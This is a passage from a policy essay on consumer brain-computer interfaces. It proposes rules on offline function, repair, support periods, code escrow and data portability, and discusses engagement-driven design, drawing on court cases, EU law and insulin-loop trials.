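The participants lost their contract claims because they had signed consent forms with the researchers, while Amgen had a separate agreement with the universities. They also lost on fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another person's interests first, because the courts thought a sponsor was too remote from individual participants to owe it. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) places these rulings in a line of cases that includes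 a 1979 Supreme Court decision and a 2007 appeals court decision, neither of which recognised a right to unapproved treatments.

Negligence claims have other weaknesses. Courts usually judge doctors by professional custom, and Saver and Saver point out that the custom in this field has been to offer little support after implantation. Many of the harms, such as a changed sense of self, are hard to present as physical injury. The FDA's approval rules also do not clearly require the agency to consider whether users will keep access to a device.

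Ethics codes set a higher standard. Since 2013, the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research, has called for sponsors to plan for access after a trial. But *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review from October 2026, notes that the studies on abandonment do not establish a universal legal rule.

A consumer is in a somewhat better position than a trial participant. Someone who pays $499 for headphones has a contract with the seller and often accepts the maker's terms directly, so the lack of a direct contract that defeated the Amgen plaintiffs may not be a problem. The FTC could also treat removing an advertised function as deception. But the maker writes the terms, and *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (US Government Accountability Office, 2024) cites experts who said that agreements between BCI developers and users may be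 predatory or unclear. Even a successful claim may be worth nothing if the company is bankrupt.

The law needs to set minimum terms that apply whether or not the buyer reads anything, because better warnings would not solve this. Saver and Saver cite a study in which, only days or weeks after the consent conversation, about a third of implant participants could not remember any discussion of access after the trial. People buying headphones will pay less attention to the terms than people about to have brain surgery.

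### Five rules, with wording

Most of the rules below adapt company pledges or academic proposals to consumer products.

**Core functions that work offline.** In July 2024, the chief legal officer of the implant company Science Corporation published *Brain-Computer Interfaces and Patients' Rights*, which promises that core features will work without a network connection. *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, an essay MIT published in 2026, proposes requiring implants to run basic walking, grasping and speaking entirely on the device, with the cloud reserved for improvements.

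The difficulty is deciding what is "core", because a maker could say that the core function of EEG headphones is playing music. A drafter can avoid this by tying the term to the maker's own advertising:

> The maker shall ensure that every core function works without an internet connection, an account or a remote server. A core function is any function that the maker advertised as part of the product when the owner bought it, except one that by its nature requires communication with other people or services.

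The rule should let the decoder run on the owner's phone or computer, since a large model may not fit in an earpiece. Local decoding is feasible for focus scores if, as Neurable's head said, the company's previous headphones did all their processing on the device.

**No subscription for functions already bought.** Science Corporation says that a maker must never restrict a neural device's full functionality through a subscription, or through conditions such as accepting advertising or surveillance. Its document is a statement of the company's own commitments, which it expects to evolve, so users probably could not enforce it. A statute could say:

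> The maker shall not make a function included in the purchase conditional on a later payment, on acceptance of advertising, or on consent to uses of neural data that the function does not require. The maker may charge for functions it adds later.

This is narrower than Science Corporation's principle, because it would still let a maker openly sell a headband with a subscription. Banning such subscriptions would be hard to justify for a meditation headband whose maker has to pay for servers. Science Corporation's stricter principle makes more sense for an implant, or for a stimulator that someone has come to depend on, because the owner cannot easily refuse a price rise.

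**A right to repair and modify.** Science Corporation also says owners should control how their devices are repaired or modified, and by whom. General repair law covers part of this. California's Right to Repair Act, for example, requires manufacturers of many electronic products to supply parts, tools and documentation, usually for seven years after they make the last unit of a model. It does not require them to keep a server running or hand over a decoder.

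Copyright is another obstacle. US law generally prohibits breaking a digital lock on software, even in a device one owns. A temporary exemption lets people do it to repair consumer devices, but it doesn't allow anyone to sell the tools for the job. A BCI law would therefore need to address locks as well as parts:

> The maker shall supply owners and independent repairers, on fair terms, with the parts, tools, documentation and software needed to diagnose and repair the device. The maker shall not use a contract, a technical lock or an intellectual property right to stop owners from repairing or modifying their devices.

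How far an owner's freedom to install harmful software should go is a separate problem, which the enforcement rules have to settle.

**A minimum support period.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Its main duties start in December 2027. The Act concerns security, so a maker could comply while switching off a cloud decoder. It also excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation, including the brain stimulators that Annex XVI brings in. A BCI law could use the same five years and cover more:

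> The maker shall display, before purchase, the date until which it will provide security updates, spare parts and any server the product uses. That date shall be at least five years after the maker sells the last unit of the model. A company that acquires the product line takes on these duties.

A support promise has to list everything a user needs. In the BROADEN trial, which tested brain stimulation for severe depression, 44 people asked to keep their implants after the sponsor stopped the study. The sponsor had agreed to pay for rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some of them could not afford.

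Money is the other weak point, since a company with 21 employees may not survive five years. For trials, Saver and Saver propose that sponsors post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate account before they begin, so that money is available even if the sponsor collapses and nobody is left to sue. This could also work for headsets at a modest cost. Suppose servers cost $3 per headset per year and a maker has sold 20,000 headsets. Two years of service after a collapse would cost $120,000, or $6 per headset. Saver and Saver admit that a fund cannot replace specialists who have left, which is a bigger problem for brain surgery than for an app.

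The MIT essay's central proposal is a code escrow rule called the Neuro-Escrow Standard. Any company seeking FDA approval for a neural interface in the highest risk class would deposit its source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained decoder) and "compiler keys" in a federal trust. The deposit would stay sealed while the company supported the device. If the company went bankrupt, ended support or shut down the servers, the deposit would immediately enter the public domain so that outside programmers could maintain the software.

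Most consumer headsets never go through FDA approval, so the duty would have to attach to the sale. The proposal also needs some repairs. An escrow agent should check that the deposit can actually produce working software, because incomplete code is useless. Deposits should exclude users' recordings. And insolvency is a poor trigger in the US, where bankruptcy law often overrides terms that take effect merely because a company is insolvent. Loss of service is easier to observe and matters more to the owner:

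> The maker must deposit with an approved agent everything needed to build and run the product's firmware, app, decoder and server software, and update the deposit with each release. The agent must give the deposit to owners and repairers, to maintain devices already sold, if the maker announces the end of support, or if a core function fails for 30 days because a server is unavailable and no successor has restored it.

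Offline function deserves priority among the five rules because it takes effect before sale, a regulator can check it by disconnecting the device from the internet, and it protects owners even if the company shuts down without warning. A headset that works offline needs escrow only for repairs, security fixes and compatibility with new phones. Owners would still need a separate portability rule to take their data or trained decoders to a rival, since none of these five provides for that.

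### Whether anyone else can own an implant

Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, offer a more basic argument for owner control. Many philosophical accounts treat an implant and its software as part of the person, like an organ, when they work together with the brain. Since the abolition of slavery, the law has held that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. Bublitz and colleagues conclude that this must also hold for implanted neurotechnology. They want regulators to tell companies now, because the rule may prevent business plans such as app stores for the brain and monthly fees.

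The argument fits Leggett's case well. If the implant had legally become part of her, NeuroVista could not have treated it as company property, however valuable its proprietary parts were. But a right against repossession doesn't settle who would have maintained the implant, for example by keeping its battery working.

The argument that an implant is part of the wearer's body is also less decisive about software. A company can hold the copyright in a program without owning the copy in someone's head, just as a novelist doesn't own a reader's copy of a book. To stop a maker from disabling an implant remotely, a law would have to say that no one may use a property right, a licence or a debt to remove, disable or restrict an implant against the wearer's will, a rule that would be easy to defend. The argument doesn't cover headbands and earphones, which are not part of anyone's body, so their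 owners need the ordinary consumer rules above.

### Security

Makers can object that publishing code, or letting owners change it, will help attackers. In response, the MIT essay cites a 2017 case in which the FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in 465,000 St. Jude Medical pacemakers. According to the essay, closed code had hidden universal unlock keys for years, and an attacker could have drained the batteries or altered the pacing.

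The case shows that secrecy does not make a device safe, though it does not show that open code is safer. The manufacturer fixed the problem with a firmware update. After a company closes, someone still has to write, test and distribute such updates.

The essay's proposal to release keys is riskier. If its "compiler keys" include the secret key that signs firmware, making them public would let anyone produce software that every device of that model accepts as genuine. A safer law would transfer the signing key to an approved maintainer. Owners who want to run other software could add their own key through a physical act that an attacker on the internet could not perform, such as holding down a button while the device is connected by cable. A stimulator should also have a hardware limit on its output that no software can exceed.

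### What the insulin trial adds

The closest evidence on modified devices comes from diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes have written open-source software that reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump. A serious error in this closed loop could kill the user.

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of one such system, with public funding from New Zealand. The researchers enrolled 48 children and 49 adults, aged 7 to 70, and assigned 44 to the open-source system and 53 to a pump with a glucose sensor but no automated delivery. Everyone knew which treatment they had. The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre during the last two weeks of a 24-week period.

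That share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection problems.

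The MIT essay says that the New Zealand trial proved the algorithm safe and effective. The trial is good evidence of effectiveness but weaker evidence of safety, because even with no serious events among 44 people, the true risk over 24 weeks could still be as high as about 7%. The trial also compared the algorithm with a pump that lacked automation, so it does not show that open-source software beats a commercial automated system. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a trial that found results similar to those of commercial systems, but that trial had only 20 participants and lasted four weeks. De Bock was also one of the researchers on the New Zealand trial.

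Participants used a specified version of the software rather than code of their own choosing. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to everyday use. It followed 558 people who set up another open-source system on their own or with community help, and their time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and its participants already managed their diabetes well. 2 Minute Medicine's *Open source automated insulin delivery is effective in management of type 1 diabetes* notes a similar limit on who took part in the New Zealand trial, which also included few poorer patients.

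These studies show that people other than the manufacturer can produce software fit to control a medical device. They are weaker evidence about BCIs, because glucose has an agreed target and a sensor that quickly shows when something has gone wrong, whereas nobody can specify the right level of attention or mood in the same way. The insulin software also had a large, highly motivated group of users to maintain it. An unpopular sleep headband may attract no volunteers, and releasing its code would then achieve nothing.

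### Liability and trade secrets

When a modified device injures someone, a fair rule would hold the maker liable for defects in what it sold but not for harm caused by the modification. The maker would have to prove that the modification was the cause. Otherwise it could blame any unofficial repair, including a new battery, for an unrelated fault. The device could keep a local record of which firmware was running, which a court could use as evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, already treats someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others as its manufacturer.

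Clear liability rules would also help owners find people willing to assist them. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that open-source insulin systems lacked FDA approval, so their use depended on clinicians willing to learn about them and support patients. Independent repairers of BCIs would have similar doubts about helping owners.

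Trade secrets are a stronger objection to escrow than to the other rules. A small BCI company's decoder may be its most valuable asset. Saver and Saver note that biotechnology firms try to keep their intellectual property free of other people's claims so that they can restructure or repay creditors. ATI's users regained their software because another company thought the rights were worth buying. Under the MIT proposal, those rights would have entered the public domain on the day ATI failed, and the buyer might have lost interest.

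The 30-day period in the draft clause gives a successor time to step in, and the limited licence stops competitors from using the code in new products. Lawmakers could allow more time for an ordinary headset and less for an implant whose user is losing a bodily function. Some loss of value would remain, so investors might offer BCI makers less money.

Saver and Saver warn more generally that special duties for neural implants could push companies towards other technologies, and point out that patients also lose access to drugs and other devices. Foulkes and colleagues disagree, arguing that brain implants are a separate category because they are invasive, are meant to last for life and create dependence. For consumer headsets, Saver and Saver's warning is a good reason to put offline function and support periods into general law on connected products, where legislators are willing. Such a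 law would not single out BCI makers, because it would also cover products like smart thermostats, whose owners have much the same complaint when the servers shut down.

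## Letting users change maker without losing data, decoder or apps

The owner of a working headset may still want to change maker, perhaps because a rival has better sensors or the subscription price has doubled. Economists call the obstacles to doing so "switching costs". For a consumer BCI, the main ones are the price of a new device, the hours spent calibrating a new decoder, the loss of past recordings, and the loss of apps that work only with the old brand. A user is locked in when these costs exceed what the better product is worth to them.

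### When a user stays with a worse product

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user's headset has worn out. She can buy another from the same maker or pay the same price for a rival's model, which would be worth $10 a month more to her, or $240 over the two years she expects to use it. Switching would cost her $320: $150 for six hours of her time spent recalibrating (at $25 an hour), $80 for the sleep and focus history she would lose, and $90 to replace her apps. Because this is more than she would gain, she stays with the worse product.

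| Rules in force | Recalibration | History | Apps | Total | Monthly advantage a rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $80 | $90 | $320 | $13.33 |
| Export of recordings and scores | $150 | $20 | $90 | $260 | $10.83 |
| The same, plus calibration data a rival can reuse | $50 | $20 | $90 | $160 | $6.67 |
| The same, plus apps that work with any brand | $50 | $20 | $15 | $85 | $3.54 |

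The last column is the total divided by 24 months. It also measures how far her current maker can let its product fall behind before she leaves. A right to export data, the rule legislators most often write, doesn't change her decision. She leaves only once a rival can reuse her calibration data.

If her headset is only a year old, she also has to count the price of replacing it, say $300 after selling the old one. Even with all three rules, a rival would then need an advantage of about $16 a month. A rule that lets her keep the hardware and run another company's decoder on it would help her. She would gain only the part of the rival's advantage that comes from software, but if that were half, or $120, it would still exceed the remaining $85.

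A rival could also pay her to switch. In the first row, a discount of just over $80 would be enough. Apple could afford that for every customer, but most BCI makers probably couldn't, so lock-in protects an established maker best against its smallest competitors.

### What the exported file has to contain

The size of the recordings is not a problem. Recording for half an hour a day on Neurosity's eight-channel Crown, stored at three bytes per value, comes to about 4 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Formats are not much of a problem either. Researchers have used the European Data Format since the early 1990s, and its files store the sampling rate, units and channel names along with the voltages. The Brain Imaging Data Structure, a convention for sharing research datasets, adds separate files for electrode positions and events during the recording.

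Event markers matter most for recalibration. When someone trains a headset to recognise an imagined hand movement, the software records when it asked for the movement and when it asked for rest. Another maker can fit a new decoder to old recordings only if it knows when each period occurred. It also needs to know what filtering the first maker applied and which electrode served as the reference, since every EEG voltage is a difference between two points. A file without these details may meet legal requirements but still be useless for building a decoder.

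Electrode placement sets a harder limit. The Crown has electrodes near the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, whereas headphones have theirs around the ears. A decoder that relies on signals from above the motor cortex gets little usable signal from a device with no sensor there, even if the file is complete. Moving from the headphones to the Crown is no easier, because the old recordings don't contain the signals the new decoder would use.

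### How well a decoder moves between devices

Older decoders were built for one task and usually need extensive recalibration or complete retraining for a new user or setting (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026, *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*). Brain foundation models are meant to change this. Developers take long, unlabelled recordings from many people and devices, hide short stretches, and train the model to predict what is missing. The model learns general patterns in brain signals, and developers can then adapt it to a particular task or person with far fewer labelled examples. Muse has begun to put such models in its headbands.

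If calibration took ten minutes instead of six hours, the largest item in the table would nearly disappear without any legislation. Results so far are encouraging but uneven. *HEAR* (2025) describes a model trained on 8,782 hours of EEG from more than 150 electrode layouts that also performed well on layouts not used in training. *CORTEG* (2026) adapted a model trained on 142-channel scalp recordings to electrodes placed inside the skull. The adapted model matched or beat decoders built specifically for the task, with a correlation of 0.554 between predicted and actual finger movement. The transfer is striking given how different the sensors are, but that correlation accounts for only about 31% of the variation in movement, and the researchers still had to fit an adapter to the new signals.

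Adapting to a new user is a separate problem from adapting to a new device. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) tested models on people whose recordings were not in the training data. Averaged across tasks, the best foundation model scored 64.61% and the best traditional model 58.12%. On one sleep dataset, the two were nearly tied at 69.47% and 69.55%.

The most useful evidence for a drafter comes from Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026), in *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*. They tested four foundation models that handle electrode layouts in different ways. One test used 128-channel recordings from 100 people with their eyes open or closed, and another used 62-channel recordings from 52 people imagining left- or right-hand movements. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output with one number of electrodes, then removed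 electrodes and checked whether it still worked.

Every model could run on the reduced layouts, but some of the classifiers did much worse. The clearest comparison was between two ways of summarising the output of a model called REVE. Averaging the output within ten regions of the head kept the predictions fairly stable, while a learned summary of the whole head gave the largest drop in performance of any setting tested. Performance on imagined movement also varied widely from person to person.

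Steglich and colleagues removed electrodes from recordings made with a single cap, so the amplifier and the fit on the head stayed the same, whereas switching brands changes both. They also trained the imagined-movement classifiers separately for each person, because they found that a classifier trained on other people did not work well enough. Methods for moving between devices also tend to need some data from the new device, according to *AFPM* (2025). A user who changes brand should therefore expect to calibrate the new headset, though for less time. If a law required only that a headset's software accept a rival's files, a company could easily comply with software that reads the files but gives wrong scores.

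Data portability cannot remove the advantage that established makers get from their large stores of recordings, because one person's exported data helps a newcomer serve only that person.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

The Chilean case against Emotiv, usually described as a privacy case, began with an export restriction. SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (2025), a summary published by Mexico's Supreme Court, reports that Guido Girardi could not export or import recordings from his Insight headset without the paid "PRO" licence, which he declined. He also complained that the company kept brain data for research even after a user closed their account.

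Emotiv answered that he had given explicit consent, that users could withdraw it, and that its research data were anonymous and so counted as statistics under Chilean law. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino argue that the data were only pseudonymised, meaning that the company had replaced names with codes, and that Emotiv never explained how this would prevent someone from re-identifying the user.

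The court held that selling the headset without the relevant authorisations and evaluation had violated Girardi's rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data, but not to give him a copy. Deletion is the wrong remedy for someone who wants to take years of recordings to another maker, because it destroys the recordings they are reluctant to lose.

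The court also told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the Insight was not a medical device because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. In April 2026, a bill setting detailed rules for Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity had passed the Senate but was still before a committee of the lower house. Congress had already passed a general data law, Law 21.719, in 2024. That law has a start date of 1 December 2026 and includes a right to data portability that the 1999 law lacked.

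The Neurorights Foundation's review of 30 companies appeared in spring 2024, before any US state's neural data law had taken effect and before the EU's Data Act applied. Its findings on weak limits and missing disclosures explain why legislators acted, but they are not a reliable guide to those companies' current policies.

### What European law already requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask any company for a copy of their personal data. Article 20 also lets them receive data in a structured, machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have the company send it directly to another company. Article 20 covers only data that the person "provided", and only where the company relies on consent or a contract and processes the data by automated means. In their guidance, EU regulators interpret "provided" to include what a device records, such as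 heart rate from a fitness band, but not what the company infers. Raw EEG stored in the cloud is therefore portable. A focus score and a trained decoder probably aren't, though the user can still ask to see the score.

The EU Data Act covers connected products more directly. Since September 2025, users have been able to obtain the data their products generate, free of charge, and have it sent to a company of their choice. A licence that charges for export, like the one Girardi declined, would be hard to defend under the Act. Makers must also design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the data.

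Three provisions make the Act much weaker for BCIs than it looks. First, it does not cover information that a company derives from the data with its own complex algorithms, which again excludes scores and decoders. Second, it forbids the recipient from using the data to develop a competing connected product. The Act does not clearly settle whether a rival that uses the data to fit its decoder to one new customer is serving that customer or developing a competing product. Third, its data-sharing duties do not apply to products made by small enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The average consumer neurotechnology firm has 21 employees and would normally be exempt.

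The Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple and Google that run platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. No BCI maker has nearly that many users, but a headset has to work with a phone, and the DMA obliges gatekeepers to give other companies' hardware free access to the same operating-system features that their own hardware uses. In March 2025 the European Commission listed nine iPhone connectivity features, including automatic pairing and notifications, that Apple has to open to other makers' watches, headsets and headphones, which would include EEG headphones.

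In the US, several state privacy laws, including California's and Connecticut's, give people a right to a copy of their data in a portable format. These rights have the same coverage gaps as the laws themselves, and none requires a device to work with anyone else's software.

### Apple's input category and the formal standards

In May 2025 Apple announced a profile called BCI Human Interface Device (BCI HID). "Human interface device" is the computer industry's term for equipment such as keyboards and mice, and the USB standard for these devices lets almost any keyboard work with almost any computer. Apple's profile makes brain signals a native way to control an iPhone, iPad or Vision Pro headset. According to Fortune (2025), Apple developed it with Synchron, which places implants through the blood vessels.

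Synchron says the profile can carry information in both directions. The phone can send the BCI the layout of the screen and its buttons, which helps the decoder work out what the user is aiming at. If the screen has four buttons, the decoder only has to choose among four targets. Sharing the layout also gives the BCI maker a continuous record of what its user is looking at, and a portability law should treat that record as sensitive too.

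A shared input profile would help users keep their apps when they change headset (the "apps" column of the table), since an app that accepts BCI HID input could work with any headset that supports it. It would not help them keep their recordings or calibration. It would also move some of the lock-in from the headset to the phone. Someone with three years of apps and settings built around Apple's profile might be able to change headset in an afternoon but find it very hard to change phone. Synchron says it wants any BCI to work with any device, but Apple controls its own profile and would have to allow this.

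Apple may also start to compete with the companies that depend on the profile. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'* (2026) reports, citing a notice on the European Commission's website, that Apple acquired Sonera, a Californian start-up whose technology senses the magnetic fields of the brain and body without touching the skin. If Apple puts such a sensor in its own earbuds, the DMA would let rival makers in Europe demand the same access to the iPhone that the earbuds have, but American makers have no equivalent right. Until Apple does so, the rule has less force, because it defines fair access by what a gatekeeper gives its own products.

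The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) observes that early movers in neurotechnology can shape its standards. The formal standards bodies are behind. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43, works on BCIs and has published a vocabulary, and the engineering association IEEE has a project on common terminology. Shared terms are a necessary start, but they don't let a user move a decoder to another maker's device, and nobody has to follow either body's standards unless a law or a large customer requires it.

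Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that people in the company's implant trial may now connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without the FDA approving each model. Regulators sometimes argue that every combination of devices needs its own safety review, and the FDA has just relaxed that position for this implant. The connection still runs through Paradromics' own system, so the interoperability is on one side only. Still, the change suggests that a headset that only records needs no fixed list of approved partners.

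### Transferable profiles and shared infrastructure

The Open Knowledge Foundation demands transferable neural profiles because, it says, BCI products are copying the lock-in of cloud and mobile ecosystems. It blames closed firmware, proprietary formats, trade secrets and functions that run only in the cloud. Its proposed remedies include building openness into standards from the start and creating new exceptions to trade secret law.

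The demand for a portable profile is right in principle but technically too simple. A profile is usually a set of numbers that works only with the model that produced it and the electrodes that supplied the signal. It could transfer almost intact between two headsets with the same electrode layout and base model, but it would be nearly useless between headphones and a headband. In that case, the labelled recordings used to create the profile would be much more useful. A transfer right should therefore cover both the profile and the recordings, and give priority to the recordings.

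In a September 2026 statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Group on Ethics discusses the layer beneath the headset, which it calls neuro-AI infrastructure. The group compares this layer's potential to that of large language models, but acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed. It asks for governance in proportion to both present capabilities and plausible future ones.

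ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists an expert group's five recommendations: stronger protection for neural data and inferences under EU data law, responsible development of brain foundation models, safeguards where neural data feeds into consequential decisions, public-interest capacity to govern the infrastructure, and a check of whether existing EU rules fit such systems. The list does not include a right to switch maker. But it does cover models and infrastructure, which a rule limited to the device would miss. Neurable, for example, licenses its sensors and software to other brands, so a dissatisfied customer could buy a different make of headphones and still have Neurable decode the signals on the same servers. Makers should have to tell buyers whose decoder a product uses.

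A publicly funded foundation model, open to any maker, would also address the advantage that portability doesn't remove. New makers could start from the same model as everyone else and compete on sensors, comfort and price. Funding the model and obtaining the recordings with proper consent will not be easy.

### What earlier mandates achieved

Phone-number portability is the best-measured precedent. American mobile customers gained the right to keep their number in November 2003. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that average prices then fell by about 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found that portability increased switching and lowered prices where a transfer took less than five days, but found no such effect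 where it took longer.

A phone number is much simpler to move than a decoder because it works the same way on any network. The finding about speed applies better to headsets. The GDPR gives companies a month to answer a request, and longer in complicated cases. By then, someone who bought a new headset will have either recalibrated it or returned it.

General rights to data have worked less well. In *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*, Wong and Henderson (2019) sent 230 data portability requests under the GDPR. They received files in many different formats, some of which did not meet the regulation's requirements, and found companies confused about what the right involved. The regulation didn't name a format or require anyone to be able to read the files.

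Britain's open banking rules did both. A competition order made the nine largest banks build and pay for a common interface through which customers can let other companies read their accounts or start payments. It opened in January 2018, had a million users two years later, and passed 15 million in mid-2025. People still switch current accounts only about a million times a year, much as they did before, and mostly use open banking to add a service to the bank they already have. Under a BCI rule, owners might likewise keep their headset and try another company's sleep app. That option would be worth having even if few ever changed maker.

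The DMA's results are mixed so far. When Apple had to show European iPhone users a choice of browsers, Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, though from a small base. Mozilla has an interest in advertising the increase. WhatsApp did not connect to outside services until November 2025, about twenty months after the main duties began, and the first two were small apps called BirdyChat and Haiket. Setapp Mobile, an alternative iPhone app store, closed in early 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated business terms. Apple has also delayed several features in Europe, saying that the interoperability rules made them unsafe to release. The browser rule, which was the simplest for Apple to carry out and for the Commission to check, worked fastest.

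### A switching rule, with wording

These results favour a rule with a named format, a short deadline and a working connection between products:

> Within seven days of a request, the maker shall give the owner, or a recipient the owner names, all recordings it holds of the owner's nervous-system activity, the labels and instructions from calibration, the scores derived from the recordings, and any decoder settings fitted to the owner alone. The copy shall be free, in the format the regulator has designated, and complete enough for another maker to calibrate a decoder.

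> The maker shall let owners save their calibration recordings on their own equipment.

> The maker shall let software chosen by the owner receive the device's live signals on the same terms as the maker's own software.

The second clause deals with a conflict between privacy and portability. A maker that processes everything on the device and discards the voltages protects its customers well but has nothing to export. Saving a copy at home gives the owner both privacy and portability. The third clause covers only reading signals. A regulator should not let outside software control a stimulator unless limits on the stimulator's output are enforced.

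Unlike the Data Act, the rule should also apply to small makers. The regulator can keep their costs low by adopting a format that researchers already use and publishing free software for saving files in it.

### Leaks, security and investment

If users can export all their data, a thief with the account password could download years of EEG in one file. The standard warning is Cambridge Analytica, where a personality quiz used Facebook's interface for outside developers to collect data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never opened the quiz. A BCI export puts fewer people at risk, because a recording concerns only the person who wore the device. The law should still require a new identity check before each export and hold whoever receives the data to the same duties as the original maker.

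Pressure on owners to hand over their data worries me less than theft, except when an employer is involved. If a worker can export a year of attention scores in a minute, a manager can ask for them. Bans on workplace and insurance uses therefore have to cover data that people hand over "voluntarily".

There are two reasons to limit the export duty to decoder settings fitted to a single owner. Trained models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, so a maker that exported its whole decoder might expose recordings of other customers. A company would also have little reason to spend years building a base model if every customer could take it to a competitor.

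The narrower duty takes less from the maker. The owner supplied the brain signals and the hours of calibration, and the company keeps its base model. It does lose some income, because customers who can leave easily are worth less, and makers might charge more upfront for the headset. Investors may also value a start-up less if it has no captive customers. However, some evidence from open banking suggests that investment could increase. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, found that investment in financial start-ups rose after countries adopted open banking policies. The income that an established company loses when its customers are free to leave can attract new companies to the market.

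They also warn that when lenders use shared bank records to set terms, people who decline to share them for privacy reasons can end up paying more, partly because lenders treat the refusal as a bad sign. This warning applies strongly to neural data, since an insurer could treat a customer's refusal to send an EEG the same way. Portability should let owners send their data to a company that provides them with a BCI service, and should give no one else a right to ask for it.

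## How a brain-computer interface could be built to hold its user

Rules on switching help owners who have already decided to leave, but a maker can also keep customers by making them want to use the product more. Engagement-driven design means choosing features because they increase the time or frequency of use, whether or not users want that increase. A BCI's app can use the scores, streaks and notifications familiar from phones. A closed-loop system can select content according to how the user's brain responds. A stimulator could, in principle, act directly on the brain's reward circuits.

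The evidence is most dramatic for reward stimulation, which is also the furthest from being sold to consumers. Experiments in which rats press a lever until they collapse are poor evidence about a headband that counts streaks, so each way of holding users needs its own evidence.

### Wanting, liking and addiction

People usually want what they like, but the brain handles wanting and liking separately. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas. The rats never sought food or drink, yet they showed the usual signs of enjoyment when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but did not seem to enjoy it more. Dopamine therefore seems to drive "wanting", the pull that makes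 a reward or a reminder of it hard to ignore, and to have little to do with "liking", the pleasure itself.

Wanting and liking also diverge in people. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that they were getting only a placebo. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more as the years passed but liked it about as much as before. A BCI maker's usage figures record how often people came back, which is a sign of wanting, but not whether they were glad they did.

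Addiction differs from heavy use. Robinson and Berridge are concerned with intense urges that continue despite dire consequences, and often despite a sincere wish to quit. Someone who happily wears a sleep headband for eight hours every night is a heavy user, while someone who uses a headset for 20 minutes a day but keeps trying and failing to stop has a problem much closer to addiction. Even with addictive drugs, not everyone who takes them becomes addicted. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use.

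### Scores, streaks and reminders

App features are the most ordinary route and the only one common in consumer BCIs today. Neurable One has badges and streaks. Mave Health sells a headset that passes a weak current through the front of the head, and Open Minds' *Mave Health Raises $2.1 Million To Launch Consumer Brain Stimulation Headset* describes daily sessions of about 20 minutes, with an app that logs them and tracks progress. Reminders may help if the benefit depends on regular sessions. But a streak also gives the user more to lose each day, whether or not the sessions help, so after 100 days a person may put the headset on mainly to avoid resetting the count.

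Brain scores could make this stronger in a way that step counts do not. People know roughly how far they have walked, but they can't check a focus score of 71 against experience. The score also jumps around for reasons unrelated to focus, such as a loose electrode. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when it predicts food half the time than when it always does, and slot machines depend on similar uncertainty. A noisy score could have some of this effect even if the company didn't intend it. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have tested it with EEG scores, and an erratic score could just as easily bore people.

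The closest observed harm comes from sleep trackers. In 2017, clinicians coined the word "orthosomnia" for an anxious pursuit of good sleep scores, based on three patients, some of whom trusted the tracker over a laboratory sleep test. Three cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that people can start to treat a number about their own body as a goal in itself. A "brain battery" score could encourage the same mistake.

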